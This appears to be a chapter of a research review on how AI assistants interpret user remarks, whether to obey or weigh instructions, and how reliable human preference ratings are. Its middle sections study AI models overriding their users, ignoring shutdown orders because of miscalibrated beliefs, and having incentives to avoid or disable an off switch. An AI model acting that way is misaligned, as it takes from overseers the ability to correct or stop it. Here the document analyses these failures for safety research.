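A literal listener uses only the conventional meaning of the words, while a pragmatic listener also considers why the speaker chose those words over others. Researchers often model pragmatic listeners with the Rational Speech Acts framework, which applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice.

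Suppose a user says, "Some of the paragraphs are too long." Strictly speaking, this is also true if all of them are too long, so a literal listener with no other information gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. A pragmatic listener also considers what the user would have said in each case. If all the paragraphs were too long, the user could have said "all" or "some". A literal listener would give the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 0.5 after hearing "some", so a speaker who chooses between the words in proportion to these probabilities says "some" a third of the time. If only some paragraphs were too long, "some" would be the only true option. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 that only some of the paragraphs are too long.

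The same reasoning recovers part of the speaker's reward function from an instruction. The listener asks which values would make "Take the spotted red one" the most helpful thing to say. The speaker presumably likes spots or redness, and the listener can use that in a patch with no spotted red mushrooms. Yang and colleagues' robot makes a similar inference from which feature a person chooses to mention. In simulation, combining this inference with the plain meaning of the sentence worked better than using either alone.

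### When people are not trying to teach

Pragmatic readings depend on a theory of what the speaker is doing, and the theory may be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this problem for demonstrations. They distinguish a literal person, who simply does the task well, from a pedagogic person, who chooses actions to teach the robot. They also call the robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

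In their example, a robot knows it may use the pavement but has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees someone use the pavement. The literal robot lowers the probability to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33. The pedagogic robot lowers it to 0, because it assumes a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. If the person was only going for a walk, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false. If the person was teaching and the robot was literal, the robot is less sure than it should be, but it still correctly concludes that grass is probably forbidden.

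Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff U:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't help.
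- A pedagogic person is someone who has adapted to the literal robot, so they do at least as well with it as a literal person does.
- The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't help.

It follows that mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher never leaves the pair better off than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person. But this compares pairs with different people, while a designer has to choose a robot without knowing which kind of person it will work with. To choose, the designer needs to know how much the pedagogic robot gains with teachers and loses with everyone else, and the ranking doesn't give those amounts.

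Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who had crossed grids of tiles in three colours, where each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their route, and also earned a bonus for the learner's points. They then compared a literal robot, which assumes people aren't teaching, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes they are. The pedagogic robot inferred the safe colours significantly less accurately from people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did from people who were. Even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly.

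Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who weren't. When the researchers simulated a group in which 70.0% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so real people must also differ from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

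Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help either. A model can get better at predicting unambiguous actions while getting worse at predicting ambiguous ones, where accuracy matters most. For example, a model of users might predict very accurately how often people who want a shorter email say "Too long", but be wrong about who says "Hmm".

### Inferring the horizon as well

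The mushroom guide presents the same danger. If a listener assumes a long horizon, it may generalize too far from a remark that was only about the present patch. Sumers and colleagues deal with this in their 2022 paper by having the listener infer the horizon along with the reward function:

P(w | remark, patch) ∝ the sum over H of P(remark | w, patch, H) × P(H) × P(w)

Here w is the values of all the features, and P(H) is the probability of each horizon before the remark. Speakers with short horizons prefer instructions, so an instruction makes a short horizon more probable, and the listener generalizes from it cautiously. A description suggests a long horizon, so the listener can draw broader conclusions from it.

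The researchers gave the participants' 2,772 remarks to several listeners. They measured each listener's expected reward in new patches and its regret when it went on to learn by trial and error. Regret is the reward a listener lost by not always picking the best mushroom.

| Listener | Expected reward in new patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | not measured | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
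| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring the horizon worked about as well as knowing it, which is encouraging because a deployed assistant usually won't know it. All of the benefit came from instructions, where the pragmatic reading added 0.42 to the expected reward. On descriptions it lowered the expected reward by 0.07, partly because the listener expected speakers to exaggerate or understate and so didn't fully believe them. This is a small version of the problem Milli and Dragan identified.

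The literal listener did worst here, whereas the literal robot did best in the experiment on demonstrations. The most likely reason is that a demonstration shows what the person values even if they aren't teaching, but a literal listener learns nothing about values from an instruction. The mushroom guides were also clearly trying to help, and they chose from short menus whose meanings everyone knew. So it seems reasonable to read users' instructions pragmatically, while remaining quite unsure whether the user was thinking beyond the current email.

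### One sentence with several jobs

All the models so far assign each remark to one kind, but a single sentence can serve several purposes. Speech-act theory, developed by the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, treats speaking as a way of acting. *DRInQ* (2026), a study of how questions work in conversation, follows Searle in separating what a sentence is about from its illocutionary force, which is what the speaker does by saying it. Its categories include assertives (which present something as true), directives (which try to get the listener to do something), and expressives. A request for information counts as a directive, so "What's the weather there?" is in the same category as "Make it formal".

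"It's cold in here" describes the temperature. Said to someone sitting by an open window, it is also a request to close the window, and said to whoever turned the heating off, it is also a complaint. As training data, the same words could be evidence about the room, an instruction, a sign that the speaker prefers the heating on, or more than one of these at once. The Osaka remark likewise both reports a fact and asks the assistant to correct the draft.

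*How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), which applies Searle's distinctions to chatbots, points out that requests and commands have the same purpose but differ in force, and that politeness can soften both. So a polite user may want a change as much as a blunt one does, but a learner that measures sentiment from the wording alone would give the blunt user's remark more weight.

### How well language models tell them apart

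Recent language models recognize most indirect requests, but do much worse when the words contain no hint of what the speaker wants. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of a scene with an indirect request and asked them to choose among four interpretations. They graded the requests by how much the listener has to work out. "Can you open the window?" is the easiest level, "I wish we had some fresh air" is harder, and "The air feels stuffy" is the hardest. On the 45 English items, Gemini 3 chose correctly 93% of the time and GPT-5.2 82%. Across all eight models, which included several small ones, average accuracy was 80% and 85% on the two easier levels and 45% on the hardest. When a model missed the request, it usually took the remark as a plain description of the scene.

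Every item in this test is a request, so the test doesn't measure how often a model mistakes a statement for a request. A learner that makes this mistake on its training data would record instructions that nobody gave. The pictures also contributed less than one might expect, since Gemini 3 still scored 80% with pictures from unrelated items.

An earlier test, *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025), also included direct remarks. Mistral-large scored 83.61% on direct remarks and 55.56% on indirect ones, while people scored 75.22% and 80.05%. Most models erred by confusing the direct and indirect readings, not by choosing at random. These models are now old, but the size of the gap suggests that accuracy on plainly worded remarks is a poor guide to accuracy on hints.

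Some models can detect what a user wants but may not act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested two small models on users who said either that they wanted concrete steps to fix a problem or that they just needed to be heard. A simple classifier could identify which the user wanted from Qwen2.5-3B's internal activations with 100% accuracy. Yet when users only wanted to be heard, the model withheld solutions just 70% of the time. Strengthening the relevant signal in its activations raised this to 98%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 88% to 98%.

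Email assistants can be less reliable when requests are worded indirectly. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword requests without changing the task, then tested GPT-5.6 Terra on both versions. Indirect wording, such as a hint or a statement of need, lowered its accuracy on questions about an email archive by 3.2 percentage points. On two tests that required tool use, its success rate fell by 22.4 and 10.7 points. The assistant mostly failed by leaving out required actions, and it didn't take significantly more wrong actions than it did with direct wording.

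At least some of the loss probably comes from a general sensitivity to phrasing rather than from hidden requests, because formal wording, which states the request openly, also lowered success on the two tool-using tests, by 13.9 and 12.2 points. Whatever the cause, developers who learn from the resulting complaints should check whether the assistant misunderstood the user before concluding that it lacks the skill.

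Developers can also put a reply in more than one category. The *OpenClaw-RL* system scores the previous answer by having a judge model vote several times on whether the reply shows that the answer was good, bad or neither. The judge also checks whether the reply contains a usable correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint. "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score, while "you should have checked the file first" produces a score and a hint. With three simulated users sharing one model, the system needed an average of 10.3 sessions to learn their preferences using both scores and hints, 14.1 using scores alone and 29.7 using hints alone. Hints alone took longest because many replies contain no correction.

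These users had simple, fixed preferences, such as no bold text or numbered lists, and they asked for a revision whenever an answer didn't meet them. The judge therefore encountered few remarks as ambiguous as "It's cold in here".

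## Whether an instruction should be obeyed or weighed

An assistant that recognizes "Make it formal" as an instruction can simply comply, or it can treat the instruction as evidence about what the user wants, as in reward-rational choice, and do whatever seems best for them. The two approaches usually produce the same email. They differ when an instruction conflicts with what the assistant has learned about the user, which means that either the user or the assistant has made a mistake.

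### When inference beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a repeated game. In each round, a person orders an action, and the robot either takes it or chooses another. Both receive the same reward, a weighted sum of the action's features. Only the person knows the weights, but the person sometimes orders the wrong action, and mistakes that lose more reward are less likely. One robot always obeys, while another estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

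Suppose a user's clients all respond better to formal emails, but the user gives the right order only 80% of the time. The assistant starts with even odds between formal and friendly. The user orders three formal emails and then a friendly one. Each order multiplies the odds that the requested style is better by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so after four orders the odds favor formal by 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. An assistant that weighs orders therefore writes the fourth email formally. An obedient assistant gets 80% of emails right however long it works, while the success rate of an assistant that weighs orders approaches 100%.

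Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that weighs orders optimally never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. It can always choose to obey, so it disobeys only when it expects a better result. If the person never makes mistakes, it always obeys. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by weighing their orders, though it learns more slowly because each order reveals less about what the person wants. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is right.

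### When the AI lacks a relevant feature

The proof assumes that the robot knows what people might care about and how they err. Suppose the fourth client is the user's old friend and would find a formal email cold. The order was correct, but an assistant with no feature for how well the user knows a client can only interpret it as a slip, so it overrules the user because of three orders about strangers.

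Milli and colleagues simulated robots that weigh a person's instructions instead of always obeying them, with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered. A robot that lacked some of the features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but eventually gained the full advantage over the obedient robot. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

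A robot may even have orders it will never follow if its model of human preferences is missing features. Suppose an assistant has drafts of one, two and three paragraphs and compares them only by length. It will choose the one-paragraph draft if shorter is better and the three-paragraph draft if longer is better. It will therefore always overrule a user who orders the two-paragraph draft because only that draft leaves out the price.

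Misjudging how often people err can matter less if a robot uses the weights that make the past orders most probable and ignores any starting beliefs. Changing the rationality parameter it assumes only rescales these weights, so its choices stay the same. This robot also follows the first order whenever any other robot that weighs orders would. The robot that is best in theory has neither property, because it combines the orders with its starting beliefs.

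### Written objectives as evidence

A reward function that a designer writes by hand is also an instruction, and it may leave something out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Like a listener who infers a speaker's horizon, the robot considers what the writer was thinking about. The feedback model is:

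P(written function, given the true one) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. Suppose the robot later has to choose between crossing seven cells of dirt, with a penalty of 1 each, and three cells of lava. Alice's reward function gives lava no value, so a robot that takes it literally counts each lava cell as 0 and drives across the lava.

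A robot that uses inverse reward design considers several true values for lava. Alice's maps had no lava, so her function would have worked equally well in testing whatever lava was worth. Reading it therefore leaves the robot's starting probabilities unchanged:

| True value of a lava cell | Probability | Crossing the lava | Going round on dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 1/3 | +30 | −7 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −7 |
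| −10 | 1/3 | −30 | −7 |

The robot can be much surer about grass. If Alice had liked grass, she would have noticed during testing that her function kept the robot off it.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, because crossing is worth 0 on average and going round is worth −7. The researchers therefore made the robot compare worst cases, which are −30 for crossing and −7 for going round, so it goes round. They acknowledge that a robot this cautious would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and expect it will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

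In simulated grids, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward function literally. When two sensors that had always matched in testing gave different readings for lava, one indicating grass and the other the target, the robot went to a target that both sensors identified. It also did better than the literal robot in a harder version, where it had only raw measurements and no category for lava. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had a harder inference to make, from behaviour planned on the labels to a reward based on the raw measurements. The experiments involved no human designers, whose mistakes may be more systematic than the model assumes.

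The same reasoning applies to a company that told its email assistant to keep every message under 100 words when it was thinking only of meeting requests. If a user later needs to send safety instructions to a client, the rule is weak evidence about what the company wants. Designers can also supply more evidence by writing a separate reward function for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the robot infers one function from all of them.

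### Why a confident AI stops listening

An AI that weighs instructions has a reason to listen to them only while it might learn something from them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for the person but is unsure whether the action is good.

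Suppose an assistant is about to send an email that will be worth 10 to the user if it is good and −20 if it is bad. If the assistant is 80% sure that it is good, sending it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A user who never errs would approve the good emails and stop the bad ones, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The table adds a user who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time:

| Assistant's confidence that the email is good | Send without asking | Ask a user who never errs | Ask a user who errs 10% of the time |
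|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 80% confidence, the assistant should ask either user, but at 99% it does better by bypassing the user who sometimes errs. Bypassing a user can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the calculation uses the assistant's own confidence, which may be misplaced.

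*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how badly things can turn out when an AI weighs an instruction instead of obeying it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of models in which a robot helps a person whose reward function it has to infer. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown. In Carey's game, shutting down is worth 0 and the robot's plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50.

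One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus, so it values the plan at 2 or 54. If θ is 1, the person orders it to shut down, but it ignores the order because it calculates that continuing is better for either value of θ. This happens in 5% of games and loses the person 50 each time, an average of 2.5 per game. Since no game can earn more than 2, the person loses on average whatever orders they give.

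Carey notes that a mistaken prior, meaning a wrong starting probability, can have the same effect. Suppose the robot has the correct formula, but its designers told it that θ is 1 only once in 10,000 cases. It also assumes that people give the wrong order once in 200 times. When it hears the shutdown order, Bayes' rule gives:

0.0001 × 0.995 / (0.0001 × 0.995 + 0.9999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.02

The robot now assigns a 2% probability to θ being 1, so its expected value for continuing is 2 − 52 × 0.02 ≈ 1. That is more than the 0 it expects from stopping, so it ignores the order and loses 50. With the correct prior, it would have assigned 99.5% to θ being 1 and stopped. A second order would raise the 2% to about 80% if it came before the damage was done and the robot treated the two orders as independent. If the designers had set the prior probability that θ is 1 to zero, no number of orders would stop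 the robot.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant can remain unsure of a person's goal even if the person is perfectly reliable. If every action that is best for the real goal is also best for another goal, seeing the person take one of those actions can't make the assistant certain which goal is real.

### Keeping the AI open to correction

Designers can try to keep the AI's uncertainty wide, as the extra features in Milli and colleagues' simulations do. But in the off-switch game, the robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. A less certain robot defers more but achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Carey adds that the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. The protection also fades as the AI learns, unless designers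 stop it from drawing conclusions that the evidence supports.

Milli and colleagues propose that the robot should obey at first while it learns. In their test, it followed the first ten orders and checked whether each order, taken alone, would have led it to choose the ordered action. If this check fails often, that suggests a missing feature, and the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise it starts to weigh orders. This robot did better than one that weighed orders from the start when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

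Carey objects that some errors pass the check. For example, an assistant might record both "save as draft" and "send" as the same action, "finish". During the trial period, it would record every order as "finish" and predict each one correctly. Once it began to act on its own judgment, it would send emails that the user wanted to save. The check would also miss the case of the old friend if that client first appeared after the trial period.

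The remaining option is to make some instructions binding regardless of what the AI infers. If Carey's robot always obeys a shutdown order, the person can order a safe action worth 1 and shut the robot down if it disobeys. Nine robots in ten work properly, so this yields 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that expects to be shut down has a reason to avoid situations where it can receive the order. A large reward for shutting down makes even working robots shut down needlessly. Rewarding the robot with exactly what it would have received by continuing removes its reason to resist, but then even a tiny benefit from bypassing the button would make it do so. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to disable it, but leaves open how to build this.

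Instructions are best treated as binding when wrongly ignoring one would be disastrous and wrongly obeying one would do little harm, as with most orders to stop. Developers can still decide separately what the system should learn from an instruction it obeys. For example, an assistant can write a friendly email to one client as ordered, while the training process treats that order as only weak evidence of what the user will want for the next client. Milli and colleagues' argument against obedience concerns what the AI should do now, so it isn't a reason to train on every order the AI obeys.

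### Whose words count as instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI announced the latest version of its document in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, also lists a bottom level of untrusted data, whose instructions the model ignores by default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

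An email assistant that follows this hierarchy would treat the same kind of sentence differently depending on its source:

| Source | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the email app | "Never offer discounts" | Instruction, within OpenAI's limits |
| User | "Offer them 10% off" | Instruction, but the developer's rule takes priority |
| User's earlier chats | The user usually chooses friendly drafts | Evidence, which gives way to explicit instructions |
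| Email from the client | "Send me your full price list" | Information about what the client wants |

The third row addresses whether to obey or weigh an instruction. The German site KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that preferences the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. A model that followed this rule would write the fourth client a friendly email if asked to, however many formal ones came before. The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. When a request is unclear or an action is costly, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

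Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new Spec that warns against both a model that follows only the letter of its instructions and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz approves of the extended discussion but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about hard cases.

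OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that its models should follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. This is a sensible precaution given Carey's argument, because a model that pursued the general good directly could justify overriding any order it judged harmful. The October version also requires the model to support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

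Anthropic relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), it hopes that its model Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct most rules itself, and to act well in cases a rule would not have anticipated. This resembles inverse reward design, since the model should look past the wording to what the writer was trying to achieve. The constitution still rules out some actions entirely. The company also wants Claude to put Anthropic's specific guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, though those guidelines should never conflict with the constitution.

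The constitution calls the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh "principals". The Decoder reports that these are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users. When Claude reads a client's email for a user, the client is not a principal under this definition, so a request in the email for a price list is a fact to consider when helping the user.

### What is known about their use in training

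Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training examples and to rank responses. Some of the preference data behind Claude therefore reflects how well an answer fits the constitution, as well as what users or raters preferred.

OpenAI has given less detail. Its *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company trains its models to follow the document's principles, but that the models in its products don't yet fully reflect them. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI said the same of the October 2026 version and is exploring new training methods to help models internalize it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models comply. These public accounts don't explain how either company labels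 cases where the model obeyed an order that the user later regretted.

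## Whether a rating expresses a preference at all

A rater may have no opinion to report, because raters give scores when asked, unlike a user who chooses to say "Make it formal." Survey researchers have known about this problem since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in preference data, and that developers should check for it before deciding how to combine raters' answers.

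### Four types of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types and propose a test and a treatment for each:

| Type | Where the answer comes from | Test | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view and answers because the task requires it | Ask the same question again later | Discard the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask again in different words | Improve the question and generalize with caution |
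| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | Swap the order of the options, and look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the interface, or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Check that the answer survives delay and rewording and fits the rater's related answers | Train on it, and allow for differences between people |

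A single rating looks the same in all four cases. If a rater picks the formal email over the friendly one, only further questions can show whether the rater cares about formality.

A constructed preference, unlike a non-attitude, still carries some information about the rater's values. The rater may choose the formal email when thinking of the client's seniority and the friendly one when thinking of warmth, and both considerations may matter to them.

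None of these tests detects a rater who consistently answers a different question from the one the developers meant. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each would give the same answers a week later. To detect these differences, developers have to interview raters or check statistically whether different groups interpret the question in the same way. If the interpretations differ, developers should rewrite the question instead of building a separate model for each rater.

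The simplest test is to show raters some items twice, which is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. On a task with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### The same answer, rated twice

In PRISM, a public dataset in which people score language models' answers, some people rated answers to nearly identical prompts more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 683 such pairs of ratings, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In about half of the 136, the models' answers weren't identical, so different scores may have been reasonable. The researchers narrowed the set to 44 pairs with the same person, prompt, answer and model, and the scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average.

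| Type | Cases | Share | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | An ordinary reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | The model repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | The model agrees with a political opinion | 63, 85 |

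These shares don't describe ratings in general, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistent scores. That excluded raters with a firm view who gave the same score twice. Exact repeats are also more likely for small talk than for complicated requests, and 18 of the 44 were greetings, thanks and the like. The researchers classified all 18 as non-attitudes, which was almost bound to happen because one of their tests was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the case.

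Another repeat test used answers that people had more reason to care about. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but the researchers still responded by dropping all slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model.

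A repeat rate can't show what share of such choices are non-attitudes. Ignoring ties, suppose every rater has a real but weak preference and picks the better answer 80% of the time. Two choices then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Suppose instead that raters have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the rest. Two choices then match with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is also 0.68. A third round wouldn't distinguish these cases, since both predict that all three choices match 52% of the time. This is why Ghafouri and colleagues also look at what people were rating, although that relies partly on the researchers' own judgment.

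### Harm ratings that change with the wording

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in the dataset that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person rated the two prompts in a pair more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

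The figure was 5% for a pair of questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, 22% for a pair about software security and 24% for the pair about the reactor. Raters probably relied more on surface wording when they didn't understand the technical content. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from three pairs and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

The paper reports that removing the least consistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation described in an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Verdicts changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so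 the 18.6% figure may combine the two counts. If so, 11% is the better estimate of how often filtering out inconsistent raters would change the verdict.

A more serious problem is that this analysis measures consistency across different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. It divides the variance of all of a person's ratings on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives 5 to a question about privacy law and 95 to a request for help with stalking would therefore look inconsistent, while one who gives 80 to anything that mentions privacy would look consistent. Removing raters who look inconsistent could remove some of the most careful ones.

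This also affects the claim that inconsistency is biased in one direction. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistent raters are too permissive. The difference could equally mean that people who react to the topic alone tend to score everything on it as harmful. The ratings of identical and reworded items are much better evidence that something is wrong.

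### Would better noise models or attention checks be enough?

Developers can already handle unreliable answers by giving each rater or item its own reliability parameter, or by assuming that some labels are flipped. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the inconsistencies, but reply that the four types need different treatments. A model that adjusts for noise doesn't show developers when a confusing question needs rewriting, and it treats an answer with no information the same way as one that is informative under a particular wording.

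The reply is right about constructed preferences and artifacts but less convincing about non-attitudes. If raters choose at random between two greetings, a reward model correctly learns that the greetings are equally good. Non-attitudes cause harm when they are biased in one direction, for example when raters with no view tend to pick the longer answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors are biased in one direction, but their evidence is the disputed link between consistency and strictness.

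A simpler objection is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently still give inconsistent ratings, and that the inconsistency varies with content and wording. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in consistency, so developers can't fix it by recruiting different people. But attention can vary with content too. A person who reads a medical answer carefully may click at random when rating replies to "Hello", and an attention check elsewhere in the task wouldn't reveal this.

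Finally, the errors might average out over a large dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt it, but they concede that nobody has shown that filtering or reweighting ratings by these tests improves the reward model. Testing whether it does matters more than finding the exact share of non-attitudes. For now, the case for repeat questions is that they are cheap enough to try.

### Facts and rule violations

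Even a careful rater with stable views will answer differently if the question changes, including when the two questions seem equivalent. Suppose a company wants a model to enforce its rule against aggressive emails to clients. It could ask raters whether each email is aggressive and apply the rule itself, or ask them whether each email breaks the rule.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan et al., 2023) found that factual labels and judgments about rule violations aren't interchangeable. People who reported whether the relevant features were present judged differently from people who decided whether a rule had been broken. Models trained on the factual labels reached significantly different verdicts from models trained on the rule judgments, and the effect could outweigh that of dataset size. The Rotman School of Management reports that the gap persisted on controversial items, and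 that extra context didn't bring the people labelling facts closer to those judging violations. A plausible reason is that deciding whether someone broke a rule includes deciding whether the rule was meant for such a case.

"Which email is more polite?", "Which email follows our policy better?" and "Which email do you prefer?" can have different correct answers. A developer who stores only "A over B" as preference data can't later tell which question the rater answered.

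### Reward collected or quality of decisions

When an AI acts over many steps, even "Which do you prefer?" is ambiguous. A rater who watches two clips of a delivery vehicle can compare what the vehicle gained during each clip or how good its moves were. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50.

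Suppose the vehicle starts ten squares from the goal. In one clip it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin on each. In the other it makes three moves towards the goal and picks up nothing. There are no other coins.

| | Three coins, away from the goal | No coins, towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −3 |
| Best possible reward afterwards | 37 | 43 |
| Total | 37 | 40 |
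| Shortfall from the best possible total of 40 | 3 | 0 |

The usual feedback model compares the rewards during the clips, or partial return. It predicts that a person picks the clip with the coins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.95. The alternative model compares the shortfall, or regret, and predicts with the same probability that the person picks the other clip. If the person compares regret but the algorithm models them as comparing partial return, it may learn that coins are bad.

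The difference between the two models is larger when outcomes depend on chance. A person comparing rewards prefers a winning lottery ticket to a losing one, but a person comparing decisions may say that buying either ticket was a mistake. Most training of chat assistants treats each answer as one step, and in that case the two models are equivalent. They differ for an assistant that works through a long task. For example, if it emails a contract to an address it hasn't checked and the address happens to be right, the result is good even though the decision was bad.

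People in these experiments leaned towards judging decisions without any prompting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move them in either direction, in three ways:

- **Showing the numbers.** Participants saw each clip's partial return or its regret. With about 40 people per group, their choices shifted significantly towards whichever number they saw. Developers can't do this in practice, because they would need to know the reward function already.
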